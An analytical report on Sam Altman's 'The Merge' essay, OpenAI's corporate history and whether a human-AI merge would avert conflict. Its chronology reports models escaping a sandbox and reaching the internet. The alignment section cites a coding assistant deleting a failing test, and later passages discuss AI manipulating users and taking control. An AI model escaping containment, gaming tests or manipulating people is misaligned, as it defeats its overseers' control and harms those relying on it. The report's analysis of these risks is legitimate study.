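# Sam Altman's idea of a human-AI merge and the conduct of OpenAI

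## Altman, OpenAI and the question of whether beliefs show in conduct

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *The Merge*, a short essay he published on his personal blog in 2017, he called a merge of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He means that people and AI would stop being separate parties, either because people come to depend closely on AI or because they connect their brains to it. Some critics read the essay as expressing a wish for biological humanity to give way to its machines. The essay has become a matter of public interest because, if they are right, that wish might affect how OpenAI handles the dangers of its own technology.

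### Altman and his company

Altman grew up in St. Louis, dropped out of Stanford and founded start-ups before he took over Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that trains and funds young companies in return for a small share of each. The Atlantic's 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, gave his age as 38 and called him the most powerful person in AI development.

Altman and Elon Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI when it opened as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The founders also wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", a phrase that fits a merge and the ordinary idea of software as a tool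 equally well.

The nonprofit became expensive to run. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, told The Atlantic that in 2017 he was unsure it would survive the year. The founders had also learned that the most impressive AI systems needed the most computing power, and in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars. Its solution was a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as an educated person in every area) benefits everyone, and its board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might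 conflict with the mission. Altman sat on the board as chief executive, and Musk had left it a year earlier.

At that point OpenAI employed about 100 people and said it was building new AI technology rather than commercial products. Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's investment since 2019 passed $13 billion, and it reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits. OpenAI's leaders then planned to split the business from the nonprofit. In May 2025 they dropped that plan for a hybrid in which the nonprofit would keep control. They completed the change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

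According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of others besides its shareholders. Ordinary shares replaced the capped ones. At the closing, the Foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the first tax filing since the change, which showed that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. The 26% doesn't include those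 rights.

The Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares, but it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace any of them. At first, though, the two boards had nearly the same members. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, is a non-voting observer there. OpenAI committed to moving a second director into the same position within a year.

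The Foundation, which is charged with putting the mission first, also has a financial reason to welcome the company's growth. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth. He presented this as a strength because the money will pay for philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against the risks of AI.

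In 2023 Altman told The Atlantic that he would raise whatever money the mission required but would not take OpenAI public. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidential papers in June 2026 for a possible stock-market listing. The company later delayed the listing. By November, Brockman thought OpenAI would be ready to list the following year, and most of its revenue came from sales to businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

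### Chronology

- December 2015: Altman, Musk, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 2017: Altman publishes *The Merge*.
- March 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit arm, with Altman as chief executive.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Within nine weeks it has an estimated 100 million monthly users, by a count from the bank UBS that The Atlantic cites.
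- July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, a group that is to work out how people can keep control of AI far more capable than themselves.
- November 2023: The board dismisses Altman, saying that he was not "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threaten to leave, and he is back within five days.
- May 2024: OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalisation.
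- August 2026: OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models and moves resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported.
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length.

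### Four terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Exceeding them at one task is not enough. OpenAI trained a system that beat the best human players of Dota 2, a complicated battle game, but its skill never carried over to anything else. A superintelligence would beat those players and also do better work than the best chemists, lawyers and programmers.

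Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a programming assistant asked to make a failing test pass could repair the program, or it could delete the test, which would satisfy the instruction but defeat its purpose. Such gaps between instruction and intent can do more harm when a system can do more without supervision.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Its best-known forecast is futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). A transhumanist who accepts that forecast hopes to be among those who merge.

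Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. A successionist could consider a galaxy full of flourishing digital minds and no humans a success, much as parents accept that their children will outlive them. People who expect AI to replace humanity are successionists only if they also think this would be good or acceptable. A critic in The Nation (2026) claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, from those who fear AI to those who want it faster, expects the age of biological humans to end. Even if true, this would not show that they are successionists.

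### Three questions

The sentence about a best-case scenario is a less definite statement of Altman's beliefs than it looks, because the essay's examples of a merge range from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. A person could hope for that kind of friendship without wanting anyone's body to change. Altman has also had nine years to revise his view.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that this belief amounts to wanting humanity replaced, because even Altman's good outcome would end in the extinction of the species. In the passage it relies on, people can either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Altman plainly prefers the merge. Whether that means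 he wants humans to survive or to disappear depends on whether a merged being still counts as human, which OpenAI's accounts and release dates cannot settle.

Whether Altman's belief shows in OpenAI's conduct is a question about causes, and answering the other two questions doesn't settle it. Even if he believes in the most radical kind of merge, and that merge amounts to replacement, OpenAI might behave exactly as it would under a chief executive who had never thought about merging with AI.

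One reason is that a belief can have no effect on current decisions. The head of an oil company may be convinced that fusion will replace oil by 2070 and still approve drilling this year because of current prices. The guesses about the merge that Altman reported in 2017 ranged from 2025 to 2075, while most of a chief executive's decisions concern the next budget or product. Altman also doesn't decide alone. Brockman and Sutskever signed the announcements of 2015 and 2019, OpenAI has had to persuade investors, and a board can dismiss him. One board did, although his quick return suggests that it was a weaker check than its formal powers implied.

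The harder problem is that the belief and commercial interest may favor the same decisions, as with the release of ChatGPT. Altman told The Atlantic that OpenAI could have kept building in private for another five years, but that the public would then have had no chance to prepare for the shock. That is a safety argument for an early release. Someone who hoped that people and AI would grow together would also want as many people as possible to use the chatbot, and so would a company with enormous computing bills and Google as a rival. The release fits all three motives, so an observer can't tell from it alone which of them led to it.

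Conduct is evidence that Altman's outlook drives OpenAI's decisions if that conduct is more likely when the outlook drives them than when it does not. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the probability of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT when it did was 90% if the outlook drove decisions and 85% if it did not. An observer who began at even odds should move from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose that a costly decision that brought people and machines closer together had probabilities of 40% and 10%. The same observer should move from 50% to 80%. The second decision is far better evidence, even though it is less likely than the first on either hypothesis. Most of what OpenAI does in an ordinary year probably resembles the ChatGPT release in this respect.

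Altman's finances complicate the commercial explanation but don't rule it out. He took no shares in OpenAI when it set up its ownership structure. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he has a salary of around $76,000 a year and made his fortune elsewhere, while Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. A direct stake therefore can't explain Altman's past decisions, though it might explain a colleague's. But he now says he should have taken the equity, and a chief executive without shares still has to satisfy the shareholders. His lack of shares rules out only part of the financial motive, and power or the company's survival could also motivate him.

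A chief executive can also come to believe whatever view of the future suits the business. The timing of *The Merge* is weak evidence against this in Altman's case. He published it in 2017, before OpenAI had shareholders to repay or a chatbot to sell, so he can hardly have written it to advertise ChatGPT. But OpenAI badly needed money and talent that year, and a grand account of the future helps to attract both.

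If OpenAI acts like any other well-funded AI company, that also would not show that Altman has stopped believing what he wrote about the merge in 2017.

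## The argument of the 2017 essay "The Merge"

*The Merge* is only about 600 words long, plus a footnote. Altman wrote it at the invitation of the publishing platform Medium and then copied it to his own blog. He didn't set it out as a formal argument, so a reader has to supply some of the connections. In order, Altman's steps are these:

1. Superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, because people eventually achieve whatever the laws of physics allow. Genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will arrive too.
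2. The merge has already begun. Phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think.
3. Two species will conflict if both want something that only one can have. Humans and superhuman AI will both want to be the dominant species.
4. Humans and AI can avoid this conflict by becoming one team, whose members all care about one another's well-being.
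5. Humans will therefore either serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away, or find a merge that works. The merge is probably the best they can hope for.

The conclusion follows only if nothing but a merge can prevent the conflict, which Altman doesn't claim in the essay. People might instead build AI that wouldn't try to dominate anyone, keep it under control, or agree not to build the most dangerous kinds. He had been firmer a year earlier, when he told The New Yorker that any future without a merge would bring conflict.

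His claim that nobody can stop superhuman AI is also weaker than it sounds, because even if science eventually reaches everything that physics permits, that could happen in 2030 or in 2130, and people might have a good deal of influence over when. Altman seems to accept this, because he ends by asking the whole world to take the matter more seriously: "Worldwide coordination doesn't happen quickly, and we need it for this." Critics often leave this ending out. Truthdig, for instance, quotes the passages about the bootloader, the electrodes and the two species but not the call for coordination, which makes Altman look more fatalistic than he was. Still, he doesn't explain what countries should coordinate on or ask anyone to slow down.

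Altman expected all this sooner than most people did. He wrote that hardware was improving exponentially, that the number of smart people working on AI was growing exponentially too, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". The mathematics is wrong, because multiplying two exponentials only produces a steeper exponential. If hardware and the workforce both double every period, their product quadruples, and after five periods it is 4^5 = 1,024 times its original size. A true double exponential such as 2^(2^n) goes from 2 to more than four billion in the same five steps. Growth like that requires feedback, in which better AI speeds up its own improvement. Altman describes such a loop elsewhere in the essay, where AI works out how to build better chips, but he gives no figures for it.

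Altman's evidence that the merge has begun does little to show that people should want one. He describes algorithms that optimize for whatever their creators chose, in ways no human could work out, and says he finds them very hard to resist. In the footnote, he compares the hacking of people's attention to a sugar epidemic and admits that he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be. A social media company can profit from his attention whether or not he is better off. If this is an early stage of the merge, people can merge with machines without joining a team whose members care about them.

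### Where the idea came from

Altman feared AI before he wrote about merging with it. *Technology predictions*, his list of overconfident forecasts, includes the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015". He answered them in two 2015 blog posts, *Machine intelligence, part 1* and *part 2*.

In part 1, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out without being hostile, because they were using resources it needed for some unrelated goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He also wrote that if humans stopped being the fittest species they might "go away", and that in some sense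 this would be evolution working as designed, but as a human he felt "we should fight it".

Part 2 is mostly about regulation. Altman wanted governments to monitor the leading developers, require safeguards and fund safety research. Past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, and a person might have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement. He wanted the first superhuman system to do no harm to humanity, watch for rival systems and otherwise have no effect on the world, though he admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system.

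The merge appears only in the fifth and last item of this plan, as the most optimistic version of how humans might coexist with such machines in the long run. "We don't have to figure this out today," Altman added. Separately, he wrote that machine intelligence might help people upload themselves and live forever in computers. A few months later, he told a conference that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015).

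By 2017 the merge had moved from the end of a regulatory plan to the center of Altman's thinking, and all that remained of the plan was the essay's closing call for coordination. His account of the danger had also changed. In 2015 he mainly feared a machine that was indifferent to humans, whereas "The Merge" describes a rival that wants to rule.

Tad Friend's profile of Altman in The New Yorker falls between the two. SFist (2016) dates it to the issue of 10 October 2016, and Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, gives its titles, "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online. Altman was still worried about catastrophe. He told a group of founders that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster, and he listed "A.I. that attacks us" as one of the scenarios. In the passages that Truthdig quotes, he predicted that without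 a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and added, "I'd love that." "The Merge" mentions only electrodes and chatbots, so someone who had read nothing else by Altman wouldn't know his hopes went this far.

Truthdig also says Altman believes that superintelligent AI and the people who have merged with it will enslave everyone who declines to merge. The remark it relies on doesn't support that, because Altman was describing a world in which no merge had happened and a conflict that either side might win.

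In March 2018 the press reported that Altman was on the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains so that scientists could one day scan them and run them as computer simulations. According to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"*, staff would connect a terminally ill customer to a heart-lung machine and pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of the neck while the customer was still alive but under general anesthesia. Fortune (2018), which covered the story on 14 March, counted Altman among 25 "paying customers", although they had only paid a refundable deposit of $10,000 towards a service that Nectome wasn't yet selling.

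"I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman told MIT Technology Review, and he was fairly sure that this would become possible in his lifetime. He had little scientific reason for confidence. Nectome's method had preserved a pig's brain so well that every synapse was visible under an electron microscope, but nobody had found memories in dead tissue. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who favors the idea, thought that mapping a brain's connections might be possible in 100 years. Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, had dismissed promises of resurrection as an "abjectly false hope". Within weeks the MIT Media Lab ended its subcontract with Nectome, Korosec (2018) reported on 3 April in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*.

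The deposit is weak evidence of how strongly Altman believed in uploading. A refundable $10,000 costs a rich investor almost nothing. Y Combinator, which he ran, had also invested $120,000 in Nectome, as it did in every company it accepted, so he had a business reason to help Nectome demonstrate demand. His words are better evidence because they match what he had told The New Yorker about a year and a half earlier.

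### Would a merge prevent the conflict?

The essay gives two very different examples of a merge, which this report calls weak and strong. In a weak merge, people keep their bodies and brains as they are but depend closely on AI or become friends with it. In a strong merge, people alter or replace their bodies or brains through brain implants, other interfaces or uploading.

Whether either kind of merge would prevent a struggle for control depends on what the AI wants. Suppose humans hold a share *h* of control over the world and the AI holds the rest, 1 − *h*. Let the AI's satisfaction be (1 − *h*) + *c* × *h*, where *c* measures how much it values control by humans. If *c* is 0, every gain for humans is an equal loss for the AI, and the two are rivals, as in Altman's essay. If *c* is 1, the AI doesn't mind who is in charge, and if *c* is above 1, it prefers that humans have control. Friendship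 and implants aren't in the formula, so they can prevent the conflict only if they change *c* or what humans want.

Friendship with a chatbot could easily leave *c* at 0, because a developer can train a chatbot to be warm and attentive without giving it any concern for the user. Friendship might still prevent a fight, because people who trust an AI completely may hand over one decision after another until they no longer care about being in charge. The AI would then have won without a conflict. A chatbot that talks to someone every day for years also learns a lot about what that person wants, which would be equally useful to an AI that already meant to help and to one that meant to manipulate.

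Truthdig doubts that friendship counts as a merge. It argues that a superintelligence can't become a biological human, so the two can form one team only if humans become digital. This fits Altman's 2016 remarks about uploading, but it doesn't follow from the essay. The essay requires the members of the team to care about one another, not to be made of the same material. Humans fight one another even though they belong to the same species, so being alike wouldn't guarantee that they care.

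An implant wouldn't settle the matter either. It carries signals between a brain and a computer, and faster communication doesn't by itself resolve a conflict of aims. If the implant can also stimulate the brain, it gives a hostile AI a new way to influence people. Uploading would do more, since a mind in a computer might run faster than a biological brain and so lose one of its disadvantages, but it would still have its own aims. Only a merge that left a single mind would rule out conflict by definition, and the outcome would then depend on whether that mind kept the human's aims or the AI's.

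One could therefore object that conflict comes from incompatible goals and has nothing to do with species. Altman's 2015 post contains a good reply. He wrote that most goals could make use of resources that humans are currently using, and that a goal such as self-preservation might be easier to achieve with no humans around. An AI with no drive to dominate people could thus still end up in conflict with them if it needed enough of the same land and electricity. This reply supports Altman's warning but weakens his case for the merge as a remedy, because if the AI's goals cause the conflict, the obvious thing to work on is those goals.

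### The slow human component

Even if a merge gave people and AI the same aims, competition might still push the human part out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that digital minds would have far better hardware than brains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, gives his figures: the components are ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster.

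If the AI in a merged system prepares a decision in one second and a person takes a minute to approve it, each decision takes 61 seconds. A rival that leaves the person out makes 61 decisions in that time. A company or army that kept the person would be at a severe disadvantage and would have a strong incentive to remove them from the process.

A faster connection between humans and machines would help with this only if the connection is what slows people down, and the available measurements suggest that it isn't. Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, aims to achieve a symbiosis with AI by increasing the bandwidth of that connection (the amount of information that passes through it each second). Altman later co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs.

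Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behavior, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, proceeds at about 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the estimate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. A typist's rate is the number of characters typed per second multiplied by the information in each character. Someone who types ten characters a second, in English so predictable that each character carries about one bit, produces about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder adds nothing to the rate because the text stays the same.

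The senses take in far more information than speech conveys. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* retraces the calculation for one eye: six million cones, the cells that detect color, each produce about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion together. The eye compresses this before passing it on. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the retina's output at about 10 million bits per second and speech at an average of 39. The speech rate is similar across 17 languages because speakers of faster languages convey less information per syllable. For Neuralink's implant, *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) puts raw recordings at about 200 million bits per second and the radio's capacity at about 1 million.

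The table compares how long each channel would take to carry one million bits.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time for one million bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Implant's raw recordings | 200 million | 5 milliseconds |
| Output of one retina | 10 million | 0.1 seconds |
| Implant's radio | 1 million | 1 second |
| Speech | 39 | 7 hours |
| Deliberate behavior | 10 | 28 hours |

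The implant's radio can send a million bits per second using 10 milliwatts of power and 10 nanojoules per bit, which is already 100,000 times faster than the person's deliberate behavior. If engineers cut the energy to 10 picojoules per bit, a target that *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* sets for future implants, the radio could send a billion bits per second with the same power. Scientists could then collect far better recordings, but the person would still need 28 hours to produce a million bits of deliberate choices.

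Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion before Neuralink existed. *SRG 4*, another of the reading group's summaries, reports that he thought brain interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence because the surgery is dangerous, the eyes and other natural channels are hard to improve on, and the brain would probably be the bottleneck anyway. More data would help little unless the brain could also make sense of it faster. Most of the brain is involved in that task, so the upgrade would amount to building an artificial mind, which people could use without brain surgery. In his 2015 post, Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the dangers of machine intelligence.

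There are good reasons not to treat 10 bits per second as a fixed limit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports an objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. Jiang adds that researchers have only measured people who act through their bodies, so thought inside the brain could be faster. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too low and people could manage 10,000 bits per second, the implant's radio would still be a hundred times faster, and the conclusion would hold.

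Jiang expects benefits from better implants, which can bypass damaged nerves, reduce errors and predict the words a patient is trying to say. But they can't remove the need for the person to choose. A word may be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, is reading it, or has just decided to keep it to themselves. An implant that waits for confirmation is limited to the person's speed. A designer could skip the confirmation, but the system would then act on guesses about the person, who would have given up some of the control that the merge was supposed to protect.

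A defender of the merge could answer that humans don't need to be fast to be in charge. They could set the goals and leave the AI to carry them out. A jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty carries at most one bit, yet it can decide the rest of someone's life. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one commenter objected that most of the superintelligence in a team of humans and AI would come from the AI. A defender of such teams agreed but argued that a human master with an AI servant would still be more intelligent than the AI alone, because the AI would be weak in some areas. Even if the AI supplied nearly all the intelligence, people could stay in charge, as the slow owner of a fast company can, provided the company obeys. But that arrangement depends on law and on the AI following instructions, and it works just as well without an implant.

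Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which cites Altman's essay sympathetically, takes the opposite view and expects that humans will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world. The bandwidth figures count against this hope if fusion means implants, but less so if it means uploading, since an uploaded mind might not have to run at the speed of neurons.

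### Alignment and refusal

A team whose members care about one another must include an AI that cares about humans. Building one is the problem of alignment, and Altman doesn't explain in the essay how to solve it. Closer contact with AI makes people more vulnerable if developers haven't solved this problem. If they have, the AI already cares about people, and the merge is no longer necessary to prevent a conflict.

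People could merge with AI gradually and correct its faults along the way, so that each step made the next one safer. A merge would then be one method of alignment among several. But it would work only while the AI was still weak enough for people to notice and fix its mistakes, and by 2017 no one person understood the algorithms that Altman describes.

Uploading is a more interesting solution, because an uploaded human would already have human values and nobody would have to program them in. But in his 2015 post, Altman suggested that machine intelligence could help people figure out how to upload themselves. If so, a very capable AI would have to be aligned, and humans would have to live safely alongside it, before anyone could be uploaded. The plan he laid out that year had a more sensible order, with safeguards and safety research first and the merge later.

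People may also refuse to merge. Truthdig argues that most would not want to become digital minds, partly because software doesn't age, so a cruel ruler could torture a digital prisoner forever. It also doubts that the billionaires who control the technology would share it with everyone else. These objections matter little for a weak merge, which can happen without anyone deciding on it. For example, hardly anyone who bought a smartphone thought they were agreeing to merge with it. The objections are much stronger against implants, since healthy people would need a very good reason to accept the risks of brain surgery.

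If half the population accepted implants or uploading and the other half declined, the two groups would have very different abilities, and by Altman's own reasoning they could come into conflict over which should dominate. The merged half might choose to look after the others, but an AI could also choose to look after people who had not merged with it.

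## What Altman has said and funded since, 2018 to 2026

Altman kept returning to the idea of a merge after 2017. In January 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company he had co-founded to connect brains with AI. By the end of 2026, he was calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become.

### A slower merge

In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), his best-known essay of the next few years, Altman proposed taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to citizens, because he expected AI to do more and more of the work.

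In The Atlantic's 2023 profile, Altman described a future he had once imagined, in which AI would go off and colonize space while humans stayed behind in a sort of nature reserve. He now called this idea "so naive". Humans in that scenario survive and may be comfortable, but they decide nothing important. In 2026 he rejected the same outcome again, using a comparison to dogs.

OpenAI was already proposing limits on AI in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, it suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. An international authority, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would audit any project above a certain threshold and could restrict it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had also considered an agreement to slow the growth of the computing power used for new models. These proposals matter for judging how new Altman's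 position of November 2026 was.

Altman wrote about the merge again in June 2025, in a blog essay called "The Gentle Singularity". (The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows.) He thought it would feel manageable to those living through it, because "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He wrote that a breakthrough in materials science one year might lead to fast brain-computer interfaces the next, and that many people would go on living much as before, but at least some would probably decide to "plug in".

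In 2017, Altman presented the merge as a way for humans to avoid a fight or a slow disappearance. By 2025, he described it as one of several pleasant things that might happen, and people could decline it. He didn't discuss a possible conflict between those who plugged in and those who didn't.

A slow merge can also go wrong if people merely depend on AI, which is all that a weak merge requires. In a public conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025, Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the summary of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). If a billion people consulted the same chatbot every day and it leaned slightly towards one view of marriage or immigration, it could change what most of them think, even though neither its developer nor the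 system aimed to.

### Merge Labs

Merge Labs launched publicly in January 2026 with early-stage (seed) funding that the press put at about $252 million. OpenAI was reportedly the largest investor. Altman's co-founders include Alex Blania, who runs Altman's identity-checking venture, Tools for Humanity, and Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer who uses ultrasound to observe and control cells.

Neuralink's surgeons insert electrodes into the brain. Merge Labs wants to exchange signals with neurons without an implant in brain tissue, using molecules instead of electrodes and ultrasound instead of wires. Ultrasound reaches deep into tissue but can't directly detect a neuron's electrical pulse. Researchers can already use it to track blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, but blood flow changes too slowly to show individual pulses. A molecule that changed how a neuron reflects sound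 when it fires could give a faster, more precise signal. People usually call this approach non-invasive, and it is less invasive than electrodes, but the molecules would still have to get into the brain.

Using ultrasound instead of implanted wires deals with one of the two main objections to a strong merge, since far more healthy people might accept an interface that didn't require brain surgery. But it wouldn't speed up human decisions, and their slowness is the other objection.

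OpenAI justified its investment by arguing that progress in computing has often followed progress in interfaces, and that brain-computer interfaces could become a natural way for anyone to use AI. These reasons have little to do with the survival of humanity. OpenAI also planned to work with Merge Labs on AI models for the research, and expected AI to help infer what a user intends from weak and noisy signals. But the system has to guess more when the signal is weaker, which puts more of the user's control at risk.

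Altman co-founded Merge Labs and is chief executive of OpenAI, which invested in it. An ordinary conflict of interest is enough to explain the investment, and so is a wish to own the next device after the smartphone. The sum is also small for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had supplied the whole $252 million, that would be about 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion philanthropic commitment.

Still, the investment is better evidence of Altman's beliefs than the Nectome deposit. He helped start a company, gave it the name of his essay and brought in OpenAI. He could have made money from many other kinds of start-up, and few chief executives of AI companies have founded one that connects brains to computers. It seems very likely that he still took the strong merge seriously at the start of 2026.

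### From February to October 2026

In February Altman told Forbes that he eventually wanted to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI. He reasoned that if the goal is to build AI that can run companies, OpenAI should be no exception, and he of all people should be willing to step aside. "I would never stand in the way of that," he said (Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*).

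Two months later, he was reassuring the public. He told Axios that the most fundamental part of being human is "not going to transform at all", a remark that The Western Journal's *Top Tech CEO Gives Anything But Straight Answer* quotes at length. He said that people have wanted much the same things, such as close relationships and time in nature, for tens of thousands of years and would go on wanting them. This defines humanity by its desires and doesn't mention bodies. By that definition, someone with a brain interface, or perhaps even an uploaded person, could still be fully human, so the remark is consistent with what he had said about merging.

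In a long New Yorker profile published the same month, Altman spoke of people who "uplevel". The word is too vague to be much evidence of his views on a merge, since it could describe an office worker who learns to manage a team of AI agents as well as someone with a better brain. Later that month, he promised in *Our principles* (2026), his statement for OpenAI, that AI would give people "more capability and agency".

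In June he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", and that deciding what is worth doing would remain a key role for people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that OpenAI had earlier planned a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now expected AI to do a significant share of the research by then "in tandem" with people. They also wanted an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. Yet in the same post they listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals, along with a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. OpenAI's plan from that month, *Built for broad benefit*, also says that AI should increase people's capabilities and that powerful systems must stay under human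 control.

Altman sounded less keen on restraint in August, on David Senra's podcast about founders. He said that society and AI models would evolve together and that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", but he complained about people so frightened of the risks that they would give up a lot of liberty for safety. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* presents him as opposing government regulation, although the sentence it quotes doesn't go that far.

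On 14 September he posted that AI must always serve people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, he said progress could go very badly if humans lost control of the future to AI, or if a single person or company ended up with too much power. Nine days later he told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, and reportedly repeated that humans must stay in control.

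At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, Altman introduced "always-on" agents called Dots, which carry out tasks without waiting for instructions. He ended by saying that "there are some parts of life that we cannot and should not automate". OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that it had put off releasing a model for safety reasons, and Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (2026) notes that Altman didn't mention that model.

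In October he told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. That month he also described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for developing AI safely, all under discussion in the industry. In one of them a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips used to train AI), in the words of The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. His describing this proposal doesn't mean he favors it. A firm that could do this would end the race, but only by concentrating power in the way Altman had warned about in September.

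### November 2026

Altman and Brockman appeared together on 18 November at The New York Times's DealBook Summit in New York. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*, a Bulgarian report, gives the fullest account of Altman's remarks there about control. He said that both men believed deeply that people must remain in charge of the future. He was hearing more and more talk of gradually handing control to AI, which they both thought was a terrible idea. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he was referring to conversations in Silicon Valley, where some people now advocate such a handover. He said it could happen by accident or by design. He and Brockman disagreed about how large the risks were and what would prevent them, and were still working towards a common position.

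Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* garbles the best-known line from the interview as "I don't want to be a Labrador. I want my kids to be Labradors." The second half contradicts both the first and the article's own explanation that Altman was talking about humans losing their agency. He presumably said that he *didn't* want his kids to be Labradors either. A well-kept Labrador has food, company and medical care, but its owner makes all the important decisions. Altman had made the same objection to the nature reserve in 2023. An AI that loved people and treated them very well could still make all their important decisions for them.

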